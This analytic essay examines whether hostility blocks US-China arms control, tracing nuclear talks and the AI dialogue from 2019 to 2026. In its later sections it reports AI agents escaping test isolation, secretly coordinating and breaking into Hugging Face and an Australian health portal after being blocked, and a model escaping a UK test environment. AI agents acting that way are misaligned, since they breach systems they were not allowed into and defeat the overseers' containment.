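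Older research suggests that calmer relations make arms control agreements more likely. *Military Buildups and Arms-Control Agreements* (Koubi, 1994) uses data from 1816 to 1992 and finds that states tend to agree on limits when military build-ups are slowing, and that conflict becomes less frequent afterwards. *Arms control agreements*, a University of Rochester thesis covering 1816 to 1987, compares treaties that limit weapons with treaties that set humanitarian rules for war. The treaties limiting weapons tended to follow periods with fewer serious disputes, which supports the view that bad relations hinder agreement. But the thesis compares two kinds of treaty, not years with and without a treaty, so it doesn't show how much hostility lowers the chance of agreement.

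*External Threats, Internal Threats, and State Support for Arms Control* (Risse, 2022) classified 1,178 United Nations resolutions since the Cold War by whether they strengthened or weakened arms control, then scored each state by its votes. Being in a rivalry had no significant effect overall on a state's support for arms control. Risse's explanation is that a rivalry gives a state more to lose from limits on its own weapons and more to gain from limits on its rival's, so the two effects cancel out, although the result would look the same if rivalry didn't matter. *Interstate rivalry, major power status, and state support for arms control* (Risse, 2025) found that rivalry with a major power did reduce support, but only among weaker states, which have less influence over the terms. This is mildly encouraging for the United States and China, since both are major powers, but a United Nations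 vote commits a state to far less than a binding deal with a rival.

Rivalry may do more to make agreements fail than to prevent them from being reached. *Conventional Arms Control Agreements in Europe* compares 22 agreements since the First World War to find combinations of conditions that go with success or failure. Limits on national forces were more likely to fail when the parties were great-power rivals. Agreements between such rivals were also more likely to fail when they delegated no tasks to an outside body.

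Less demanding measures between rivals are fairly common. The University of Tübingen's *Dataset on Confidence-Building Measures* lists 303 treaties and organisations that served as confidence-building measures from 1945 to 2006 between states with a history of rivalry. It scores how effective each should be, not whether it worked.

Lists of past agreements make rivals look more cooperative than they are, because the lists omit failed attempts, which may leave almost no record. Obama's officials tried to arrange talks on strategic stability between the American and Chinese militaries but never got them started, according to Thornton. In 2020 the Trump administration set a place for China at its nuclear talks with Russia in Vienna, and China dismissed the empty seat as "US performance art". The cases in the table also come from only two relationships, so they are less independent than they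 seem, and the more demanding ones all involve Moscow.

### Why China has refused nuclear limits

China's refusal to limit its nuclear weapons is much older than the recent low in relations. Its officials argue that the countries with the largest arsenals have "special and primary responsibilities" to cut first. Van der Horst and Niu, in *Navigating Multipolarity*, cite estimates of 3,708 warheads for the United States, 4,380 for Russia and about 500 for China, whose arsenal has been expanding quickly. An equal cap would let China keep building, so they expect Washington and Moscow to reject it. A freeze at current levels would make China's inferiority permanent unless the other two made deep cuts.

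Chinese specialists use "strategic stability" in two ways, according to *Chinese perspectives on strategic stability engagement with the United States*, a Brookings essay by a Chinese arms control expert. Some mean stability in the relationship as a whole, with nuclear weapons as one factor among many, which helps explain why Chinese participants often raise general topics in nuclear talks. Others, including the essay's author, mean a situation in which neither side has much reason to launch a nuclear attack or engage in an arms race.

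For the second group, the main problem is whether enough Chinese weapons would survive an American attack to strike back. China long protected its small arsenal by hiding its size, so that no attacker could be sure of having destroyed it all. Later it added mobile missiles and submarines. American missile defences might still intercept the missiles that survived. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a first strike destroyed 90% of an arsenal. A country with 200 warheads would have 20 left, and a few dozen interceptors might stop many of them, while a country with 4,000 would have 400 left, far too many to stop. A small nuclear power therefore has more to fear than a large one from both missile defences and inspectors, even when relations are fairly good.

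Chinese experts would like Washington to accept that each country is vulnerable to the other's nuclear weapons. Some Americans say this vulnerability is unavoidable. Others fear that acknowledging it would make China bolder with its conventional forces, for example against Taiwan. Golden Dome, Trump's planned missile defence system, has convinced some Chinese scholars that Washington has abandoned strategic stability. Thornton says Beijing values uncertainty about how it would respond in a crisis over Taiwan because it thinks this makes Washington more careful.

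Americans have also broken off nuclear exchanges. In the early 1990s China showed American scientists its nuclear weapons laboratory and test site, but the United States withdrew its offer of a return visit to Nevada. The two countries' weapons laboratories began an official exchange in the mid-1990s, which ended after a 1999 congressional report accused China of stealing warhead designs. Later attempts to revive it failed. According to the Brookings essay, these episodes left Chinese organisers worried that Washington would obstruct cooperation again.

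At the most recent official talks, in November 2023, the American side pressed for more openness about China's arsenal and made little progress. Beijing suspended the talks the following July, and its foreign ministry said the political atmosphere for them was "seriously compromised" (quoted in Lubianetsky 2024, *New Nuclear Age, New Nuclear Problems*). Bad relations stopped the meetings, but better relations probably would not have produced an arms limit, since China had also refused one in friendlier times. The closest the two countries came was in 1998, when Bill Clinton and Jiang Zemin agreed not to aim nuclear missiles at each other's countries, a promise that nobody could check and either side could reverse in minutes.

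In Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Xi, Trump and Putin announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, a small sign of movement. They set out no steps towards limits, but Xi's statement left out China's usual condition that the United States and Russia first make deep cuts, as the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) points out. Trump said that morning that China had asked whether the United States would give up 2,000 weapons if China halted its build-up. If his account is accurate, the two sides are at least discussing terms, though ones that Trump called "a hard thing" for him.

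### Regulating behaviour before numbers

Some specialists want to set aside the size of arsenals for now and start with what armed forces do. Kühn and Williams (2024), in *Behavioral Arms Control and East Asia*, propose informal commitments to avoid actions that could turn a crisis into a nuclear war. These could be joint or unilateral statements, with no treaty for the US Senate to block, and they could cover cyberspace, outer space and AI as well as nuclear weapons. Their suggestions for Washington and Beijing include:

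- not attacking early-warning satellites or nuclear command systems early in a crisis;
- keeping AI from making nuclear decisions without human oversight;
- not testing weapons that travel partway round the Earth in orbit and can arrive from unexpected directions;
- giving notice of missile launches;
- explaining their nuclear doctrines to each other, and possibly an American statement that the two countries are mutually vulnerable.

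The approach suits China's position because it would not require counting Chinese warheads. Biden and Xi agreed on the second suggestion, human control over the use of nuclear weapons, seven months later.

In 1991 and 1992, Washington and Moscow made unilateral cuts to their nuclear arsenals. President George H. W. Bush announced that he was withdrawing most short-range nuclear weapons and challenged Moscow to do the same, and Gorbachev and then Yeltsin did so. Lubianetsky puts the total at about 17,000 weapons and notes that a handful of officials had drafted Bush's plan in three weeks. But the Cold War was ending and the Soviet Union was collapsing, so these cuts are weak evidence of how rivals who still expect to compete for decades would act.

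Kühn and Williams acknowledge that someone has to decide which behaviour counts as responsible. The United States and its allies have led most recent efforts, and China may suspect them of writing rules that suit themselves. Beijing often says that crisis prevention should come before crisis management. Kühn and Williams explain that by this it means American ships should stop patrolling near its coast. American allies in Asia may worry about being left out. A greater difficulty may be that the 2014 memoranda also set rules of behaviour, and by American accounts China ignored them most when tension was high.

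Missile launch notices are a good test of how much hostility matters for such modest steps. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* describes a three-way agreement on them as one of the more feasible next moves after Shenzhen. China has had a formal agreement of this kind with Russia since 2009. It also warned the United States and other countries before it fired missiles into the Pacific in 2024 and 2026, but it has rejected calls to commit itself to doing so. Since China accepts the obligation towards a friendly power, it probably objects to making the same commitment to Washington, and hostility may be blocking a measure that would require very little of it.

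## The diplomatic record on AI from 2019 to 2026

American and Chinese officials held their first talks devoted to AI in May 2024 and announced no others until 2026. The two governments have published two substantive bilateral agreements on AI. In November 2024 they promised to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and in September 2026 they agreed to set up a dialogue and an incident channel. Most of the remaining record is agreements to talk and a few claims that only Washington has made.

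### Experts before officials

The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University began unofficial talks on AI and national security in October 2019, when US-China relations were already getting worse. The first trade war was more than a year old, and Washington had put the Chinese telecoms company Huawei on its export blacklist that May. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and John Allen, a retired American general who was then president of Brookings, led the two sides. Among other things, the experts discussed which targets should be off limits to weapons that use AI.

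The expert talks continued after August 2022, when Beijing cut off several military contacts. Experts can keep meeting through a crisis more easily than officials because they can't commit their governments to anything. It is harder to tell whether the talks influenced what the governments later agreed. The talks gave officials a shared vocabulary, but the United States had adopted the rule on nuclear launch decisions for its own forces in 2022 and might well have proposed it to China without them.

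### From Woodside to Geneva

US-China relations and the perceived danger of AI had both changed by the time Biden and Xi met at Woodside, near San Francisco, in November 2023. Sullivan and Wang had revived their private channel, and OpenAI had released ChatGPT a year earlier. Two weeks before the summit, both governments had signed the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries and the European Union warned that the most advanced models could cause catastrophic harm.

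The two presidents agreed that their governments should hold talks on the risks of advanced AI. The South China Morning Post had reported that they would promise to keep AI out of autonomous weapons and the control of nuclear warheads, but they made no such promise. Their officials then took six months to arrange a single meeting.

That meeting took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra, who handled technology at the National Security Council, and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation. Yang Tao, the head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese one. Both governments called the talks constructive. But by their own accounts, the Americans complained about misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese protested against American restrictions on China's AI industry. The two sides produced no joint text and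 set no date for a second round. Sullivan and Wang discussed one in Beijing that August, but it did not take place under Biden.

A dispute over American chip controls explains why the talks stalled better than a decline in relations does, since relations were improving that spring and the two militaries were talking again. Washington wanted to discuss the risks of AI and treated its chip controls as a separate matter of national security, while Beijing saw little point in discussing safety with a government that was trying to hold back its industry. On the day of the talks, Biden announced higher tariffs on Chinese electric cars, semiconductors and other goods. China chose a diplomat responsible for relations with America, which suggests that it saw the meeting as part of the wider relationship, so the chip dispute was hard to keep out.

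### The promise on nuclear weapons

Six months after Geneva, on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also said their countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. The White House and the Chinese foreign ministry both included the nuclear commitment in their published accounts of the meeting, confirming that both sides accepted it.

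American officials had worked for months to get China to commit to human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In early May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, pointed out that the United States, Britain and France had each made such a commitment, and publicly invited China and Russia to do the same. China suspended its nuclear arms control talks with Washington in July. Sullivan met Xi during a three-day visit to Beijing at the end of August, and Xi joined Biden in making the commitment when the two presidents next met, in November.

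China may have accepted the promise while refusing nuclear talks because the promise required nothing that those talks would have demanded. Beijing did not have to reveal how many warheads it had, admit inspectors or change any plan known to outsiders. Relations and the perceived danger had changed little since the summer, but the timing was different. Trump had won the presidential election 11 days before the Lima meeting, so it was Biden's last chance to secure the promise from Xi in person, and Beijing could not know whether the next administration would offer anything similar.

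### The gap in 2025

Neither government announced any official talks on AI in 2025. The American officials who had run the earlier talks left office with Biden, and their successors saw AI mainly as a race. On his first day in office, Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI safety. In February, Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation at a summit in Paris. China signed the summit's statement, but the United States refused to. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just released a model close to the best American ones, which made the American lead look less secure.

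In July 2025 the two governments published rival plans for AI within three days of each other. The American plan called for winning the AI race, while China proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation when it launched its own. When Trump and Xi met in Busan that October, Xi listed AI among the areas where the two countries could cooperate, according to the Chinese account, but the truce they agreed was about trade.

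The talks had already lapsed in 2024, when relations were improving, so the trade war does not fully explain the gap. The change of administration probably mattered at least as much as the trade war. Trump's officials also rejected international governance of AI in forums where China was not the main issue, so they might have dropped the talks even without a tariff dispute.

### The Beijing summit of May 2026

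Trump went to Beijing in May 2026, the first visit to China by an American president since 2017. The trade truce had by then held for more than six months. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit begins with an agreement to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability" on the basis of fairness and reciprocity. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compares the two governments' accounts and finds that Washington used the phrase to promote a set of deals, while Beijing used it to promote a doctrine for the whole relationship. *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* (2026), a collection of expert comments from Stanford University's DigiChina project, traces the phrase to February, when the US government first adopted the term "strategic stability" for its relations with China.

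In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) reports that the two sides also agreed in Beijing to start a new round of talks on AI safety. The former American officials Chow interviewed thought talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. That is a good reason to talk to a rival, but Chinese officials who read the interviews would have a reason to disclose less.

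Two months later, the governments still had not announced a format for the talks. Reuters reported on 21 July that they were planning an official dialogue. Four days earlier, at a conference in Shanghai, China had formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators took the American interest as a sign that Washington feared losing the AI race. They also expected Washington to tighten its controls on Chinese AI whatever the talks produced, but Beijing still took part.

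### The Washington summit of September 2026

The talks on AI finally took place in September, as part of the trade negotiations. Xinhua, China's state news agency, described "candid, in-depth and constructive exchanges" in *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), which China Daily published on 21 September. According to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* ("China-US AI dialogue makes its debut") in United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, Bessent and He Lifeng, the Chinese vice-premier in charge of trade negotiations, led the talks. The newspaper counts them as the first session of the new dialogue.

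Diplomats and security officials ran the Geneva talks in 2024, but by 2026 the negotiators who had ended the trade war had taken over. The trade war had created a channel between senior officials who met often and could reach their presidents, and the two governments used it for AI. The drawback is that neither Bessent nor He is responsible for armed forces or oversees an agency that tests AI models.

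Xi's three-day visit to Washington ended on 25 September. The Chinese foreign ministry's statement on the summit announced a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" and a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits (The Straits Times, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*). The White House also announced both, with the next session of the dialogue due by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries, although CBS News noted that the Chinese statement gave few details. The memorandum is not specifically about AI, but the military channel would matter if an AI system caused an accident between their forces.

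The two accounts differ on one point, whether the presidents agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers. The White House said they had, and Trump wrote on social media that Xi "seemed to like" the term. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, the Chinese foreign ministry said only that it attached importance to the American position and respected the American wording. The ministry continued to use "artificial intelligence" in its own texts. The disagreement is trivial, but it is a reason for caution about later claims, because the White House presented as agreed something that Beijing had merely declined to contradict.

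Three days after the visit ended, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun described the AI talks as part of building the new relationship of strategic stability, while insisting that the United Nations should have the central role in governing AI, according to Xinhua's Japanese service. For Beijing, then, the talks served the relationship as well as AI safety. If it values them partly for that reason, it may also suspend them to show displeasure, as it did with the nuclear talks in 2024.

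### A channel without a definition of "incident"

Neither government has published a definition of an AI incident or announced that the channel is working. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, told VOA for *US, China plan AI incident channel* that before it can work, both countries need domestic systems requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one side notifies the other, and probably employ technical staff to handle the alerts.

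The experts who have suggested a threshold disagree. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. An agent built by OpenAI recently broke into an Australian government health data portal. If the portal had been Chinese, the break-in would have met Triolo's test but perhaps not Chan's, since an intrusion can expose records without shutting anything down.

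Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, separates accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A warning line is better suited to accidents. A government that had ordered an attack would not want to report it, and the target government might not want to reveal how much it knew. Governments might not believe even an honest warning. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, says it is unclear how either government could assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way if AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure.

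The staffing is just as unsettled. Sisson thinks an incident affecting nuclear command and control should quickly reach both leaders, which implies a link to the presidents' offices. Engineers would be better suited to handle routine reports about misbehaving models. A single line run by finance officials would not serve either purpose very well.

### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, their third meeting that year. Three days earlier, the US government had restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. The midterm elections and a series of technology outages in the United States had given Trump more reason to look careful about AI.

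Some reports of the meeting described a much larger agreement than either government has documented. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) said the leaders had agreed to establish minimum guardrails for AI safety but had not gone into what "superintelligence" meant. The next day Trump told reporters in Washington that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". He was describing a future step, and he did not say what the guardrails would contain or when the governments would negotiate them, as KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) points out.

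The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), contains no guardrails of any kind. It supports less of the American version than the headlines suggested:

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrails on AI | Trump: the two leaders will make some | Nothing |
| Military use | Bessent: humans must always be involved | Xi: AI must always remain under human control; nothing about armed forces |
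| Communication about risks | Bessent: expects an exchange on testing models | Xi: the two countries should communicate and coordinate more |
| Cooperation on AI | Trump: both leaders want regulation | Trump called for cooperation on "super intelligence" |

Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report for Trump's remark about regulation. The Chinese account, in which Xi calls for human control, is compatible with what Trump and Bessent described but doesn't commit Beijing to it.

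Bessent's account of the military understanding is also inconsistent about its scope. In the same interview, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, he said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that no "major military operation" should start without a human. The first version would cover a drone choosing a target during a battle, while the second might cover only the order to begin it. More than a week later, neither government had explained how it would monitor the understanding, according to TechRadar.

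Washington and Beijing both published closely matching accounts of the 2024 nuclear promise and the September 2026 incident channel. By that standard, the Shenzhen meeting produced no new agreement on AI, though it may have produced an oral understanding that officials will later turn into an agreement.

### The declaration with Russia

Putin joined Trump and Xi in Shenzhen later the same day, and the three issued a declaration that does not mention AI. Xinhua's *Full text* (2026) has four points. The first three concern reform of the United Nations, supplies of refined petroleum products and limits on the International Criminal Court. In the fourth, the leaders reaffirm that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

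Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'* reported that the leaders also pledged closer cooperation on AI. They may have discussed it, but they didn't include it in the declaration. It is unlikely that one translation simply left out a paragraph, because the versions published by the White House and the Russian and Chinese foreign ministries differ mainly in the order of the names, according to Ozimek (2026), in *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks*.

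The sentence about nuclear war is also old. Ronald Reagan used it in 1984, he and Gorbachev adopted it in Geneva the following year, and the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France repeated it together in January 2022, seven weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine. The planned three-way dialogue is new. It would be a natural place to ask Russia to make the same promise about human control that Biden and Xi made, but the leaders did not put that on its agenda.

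### The missing November session

It is unclear whether the November session of the AI dialogue took place. United Daily News gave the date as 27 November and said that the two teams were still settling the agenda and the participants. On 24 November, Caixin, a Chinese business magazine, still described the session as due that month. The description appeared beside *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* ("What should the China-US AI dialogue discuss next?", 2026), an article by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri on what developers should have to do before they release a system. By early December, neither government appeared to have announced that the session had happened.

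The silence is mild evidence that the officials did not meet. Beijing publicised the September talks on AI promptly. When a new working group on farm trade met on 23 and 24 November, China's commerce ministry announced the meeting the next day, according to Anews' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026). But governments have more reason to be discreet about AI than about farm products. China's foreign ministry was already reluctant to discuss the dialogue in October. Asked when it would meet and whether senior officials would attend, spokeswoman Mao Ning told a reporter to ask the responsible department, without naming it, according to the financial news site Wallstreetcn.

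The two sides may also have treated the Shenzhen summit as the dialogue session. Bessent had said on 10 November that the summit would advance the dialogue, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). If the summit did serve as the session, the leaders and their trade negotiators held the talks, and the exchange on testing methods that Bessent expected would still need a meeting of people who test models.

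### Military AI at international conferences

The two countries' behaviour in larger forums has not followed the state of their relations. The Netherlands started the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) conferences in 2023. At the first one, in The Hague that February, the United States and China both endorsed a general call for responsible military use of AI, less than two weeks after an American fighter shot down the Chinese balloon.

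US-China relations were much better by the second conference, in Seoul in September 2024. About 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed a more detailed "blueprint for action", but China did not. At the third conference, in the Spanish city of A Coruña in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a set of principles. Neither the United States nor China signed, although they had reached a truce in Busan three months earlier.

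The texts became more specific from one conference to the next, which may explain why China stopped endorsing them. The US position changed under Trump's administration, including at the United Nations. In December 2023 the United States was one of 152 states that voted for a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, while China abstained. In November 2025, a week after Busan, the United States voted against a similar resolution in the Assembly's disarmament committee. Only four other states did, including Russia but not China. The United States also opposed a resolution that year on the risks of AI in nuclear command and control, even though it had made its own promise on the subject.

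Washington and Beijing have found it easier to support each other's texts on civilian AI. In March 2024 China co-sponsored an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, and in July the United States co-sponsored a Chinese one on helping poorer countries use the technology. The UN General Assembly adopted both without a vote. But this cooperation did not last, and in February 2026 the United States was one of two countries that voted against the members proposed for a UN scientific panel on AI, which China supported.

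None of these votes imposed any limits, so they are weak evidence about what the two countries would accept from each other. But they make it harder to argue that the general state of relations determines what each will sign. Under Trump, the United States has turned away from multilateral texts on AI while becoming more willing to deal with China directly.

### Why 2026 is a confounded test

Set against relations at the time, the whole record looks like this, with rungs counted on the ladder of agreements from a joint statement (1) to a verified treaty (6):

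| Step | Relations just before | What else had changed | Rung reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brookings-Tsinghua talks begin, October 2019 | Worsening; trade war | Growing military interest in AI | None (unofficial) |
| REAIM in The Hague, February 2023 | Very bad; balloon crisis | ChatGPT released | 1, with many other countries |
| Woodside summit, November 2023 | Recovering | Bletchley Declaration | None; agreement to talk |
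| Geneva talks, May 2024 | Recovering, but chip controls and new tariffs | Little | None |
| Lima promise, November 2024 | Regular contact; American public hostile | Trump elected | 1 in form, a minimal 4 in content |
| No talks, 2025 | Trade war, then a truce | New administration in Washington | None |
| Beijing summit, May 2026 | Improving | More capable models | None; agreement to talk |
| Washington summit, September 2026 | Warm between leaders | AI agents had broken into outside systems | 2 agreed, not known to be working |
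| Shenzhen meeting, November 2026 | Warm between leaders; new chip limits | Technology outages; American midterms | None confirmed; 4 in content if Bessent is right |

The rule about nuclear weapons in the Lima statement is the only step beyond rung 2 on AI that both governments have published. They agreed to it before the trade war and the truce, when President Biden was about to leave office.

The two countries agreed on more about AI in 2026 than in the year before, but better relations may not be the reason, because other possible causes changed at the same time. AI systems became more dangerous and their failures more visible. The negotiators were new, and Trump's confidence in the American lead may have made him readier to talk, as Chan suggested to The Straits Times. Any of these changes, or the improvement in relations, could have produced the dialogue and the channel.

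The timing is weak evidence that better relations alone were not enough to start talks on AI. Relations began to improve at Busan in October 2025, but the governments announced no such talks for more than six months. But the presidents didn't meet between Busan and Beijing, and officials often save announcements for a summit, so the delay may reflect only the diplomatic calendar.

A clearer test needs a period in which relations and danger move in different directions. The years since 2019 include bad relations with less capable AI and better relations with more capable AI, but no serious break in relations while both governments are alarmed about AI, which is the situation the claim is about. If the two governments let the trade truce lapse in January 2027 but keep setting up the incident channel, shared danger will look like the stronger cause. If Beijing suspends the AI talks in response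 to a new tariff or an arms sale to Taiwan, the case for hostility as the cause will be much stronger than the record so far has made it.

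## Security pressures for and against restraint

In 2026, AI models exposed serious flaws in software that banks rely on, and AI agents broke into real computer networks. Officials in Washington and Beijing cited such dangers as a reason both to talk to each other and to strengthen their own side. Their statements are weak evidence of their motives, because a government that wants talks for the sake of trade can cite safety as a respectable reason. The order of events and steps that require a government to give something up are more useful evidence.

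### Hacking ability

Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but withheld it from public release to keep hackers from exploiting it. When Trump visited Beijing in mid-May, banks and other companies were urgently repairing weaknesses that Mythos had exposed, and the US Treasury was helping the 11 largest American banks do so, as Lawder reports.

Mythos probably influenced the American side of the May talks. Bessent was dealing with the banks' defences and with China at the same time. *US can hold AI talks with China* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports that in Beijing he promised a protocol "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". The Trump administration had announced no AI talks with China in 2025, before Mythos existed. But the trade truce had also calmed relations by May, and Bessent said another reason for talking was that the United States was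 "in the lead".

On 13 September Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, wrote that Mythos and a cybersecurity model from OpenAI could pose serious risks to China's critical infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. He called for stronger AI security. Bessent worried about criminals and terrorists getting hold of American models, while Chen described the models themselves as a risk to China. A protocol against non-state actors would not stop the American government from using such a model against China.

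### Agents that left their tests

An AI agent can cause an international incident without anyone ordering an attack. In mid-July, OpenAI agents taking a security test got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Prasad reports in *AI Is Advancing Fast, But Can Humans Still Control It?* that about 1,200 agents had found an unauthorised way to communicate and that hundreds joined the intrusion.

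The break-in at the Australian health portal happened a month earlier, on 18 June. OpenAI had asked an agent to research public spending on medicine, and when the portal blocked some of the information, the agent got round the restriction. The company discovered this on 11 August and told the Australian agency on 10 September, in an email to a public mailbox (TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026)). Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, expressed "extreme concern" to reporters (ABC News' *'Extreme concern'* (2026)). OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

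Other companies have had similar failures. The Tribune's *In world's 1st, AI agent hacks Australian health portal* notes that Anthropic, Google and Meta have disclosed cases of their agents accessing outside systems. In August, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, escaped a test environment at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models.

The timing is consistent with runaway agents having led Washington to propose the AI incident channel, but the Australian breach is unlikely to have been the cause. Bessent put the proposal to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September (Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*), three days before Albanese announced the breach. American officials may have heard of it privately, because Australia's signals intelligence agency had known since 15 September. The Hugging Face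 intrusion seems a likelier cause, because it had already been public for two months. Bessent later said that his talks with He Lifeng had covered uncontrolled agents and the use of AI by non-state actors for cyber or biological threats (Brown (2026), in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*).

Bessent also told Brown that Kimi had sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic, and that this had "made the Chinese realize that this is a very powerful technology". No Chinese official has confirmed his account, and he had an interest in portraying Chinese models as dangerous. Chinese publications did take notice of the Hugging Face intrusion. A commentary published on 24 July on the website of Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, said that something people had long feared had finally happened. It called for clear limits on what agents may decide and for records of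 what they do. It also blamed the American preference for leaving AI to the market.

The delay in Australia shows a weakness in the planned US-China channel: a government can pass on only what it knows. OpenAI told a friendly government about the breach 84 days after it happened and 30 days after discovering it. Washington would have had nothing to tell Beijing during that time unless American law or a private arrangement had made the company report sooner.

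Even a prompt alert might be hard to interpret. In *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications*, Qi (2026), who teaches at Peking University, suggests giving such a channel a narrow purpose. The two governments would use it to establish whether an anomaly is real, whether someone has faked it and whether it is spreading, and would leave blame for later. Each message would cover points such as when the incident happened, which sector it affected, how confident the sender was about who caused it and what the sender had done to contain it. Leaving blame for later makes sense because two hostile governments can exchange times and places more easily than they can agree on who was responsible.

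### Biological weapons and small groups

Preventing AI-aided bioterrorism is close to a purely common interest, since neither government would gain if terrorists released a pathogen. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University describes a growing worry that small groups or even individuals could acquire abilities that only advanced state laboratories once had (essay in Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*). Bessent raised the same danger in September. But neither government has tied a specific joint measure to it, and officials cannot point to an incident as vivid as the one at Hugging Face. Fear of such an attack plausibly influences policy, but there is less evidence for its influence than for that of hacking.

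Some dangers from non-state actors fall less evenly on the two countries. Prasad reports that people in northern Yemen tried to use Anthropic's Claude for work on advanced missile systems. They built a simulation toolkit, but Anthropic found no evidence that they had produced a working weapon. The Houthi movement, which controls most of northern Yemen, has fired missiles at American warships, so Washington has more to fear from such a case than Beijing does.

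China could also lose more by keeping strong models away from such groups. Many Chinese companies release open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Bessent complained to Brown that these models are "80%, 90% as powerful" as American ones, lack guardrails and can go anywhere in the world. If Beijing restricted them, its companies would lose one of their main attractions to foreign customers. There is also a security argument against restricting them. Hugging Face used an open-weight Chinese model, GLM-5.2, to investigate the July intrusion because American models with tighter restrictions had proved less useful.

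### Loss of control in Chinese official writing

Chinese regulators were writing about losing control of AI before the incidents of 2026. A safety framework issued under China's internet regulator in September 2024 said that a future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. A new version in September 2025 added a scenario in which an AI suddenly becomes much more intelligent. The first version came out while relations were recovering, two months before Biden and Xi made their promise about nuclear weapons. The second came out after the tariff war of spring 2025, so official concern grew even though relations had worsened. In July 2026 Xi himself said that AI should "always remain under human control".

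Qiushi went further in an essay published on 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen meeting. *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the real challenges of global AI governance") says that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It warns that in an "intelligence explosion", AI could develop goals that humans don't expect and might even threaten human survival. It also says that military command systems are shortening the time for decisions, so an algorithm's mistake could quickly escalate a conflict.

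*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called the Qiushi essay's language on existential risk the strongest to appear in so authoritative a Chinese outlet. It adds that some people may read the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and that the essay does not call for slower development. Qiushi's website reran the warning on 27 November, so the friendly summit had not made the subject unwelcome. Chinese companies show little sign of holding back. Zhipu, for example, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", a step towards the explosion that Qiushi warned of.

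The essay's proposals give some support to the claim that bad relations block arms control. The essay blames unnamed countries for repeated export controls and says that falling trust between major powers has made it hard to cooperate on military AI or joint risk assessment. It recommends long-term dialogue on autonomous weapons, but would first build trust through work on less sensitive matters, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. Even a writer who thinks AI may threaten human survival would therefore leave the military questions until later. But a party journal would probably blame American export controls in any case, so the essay is better evidence of Beijing's negotiating position than of what makes cooperation difficult.

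### Military programmes

The US and Chinese armed forces both expect AI to help them win wars. On 30 September 2026, within a week of Xi's departure from Washington, the US secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). The Pentagon had already asked Congress for $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in the 2026 fiscal year.

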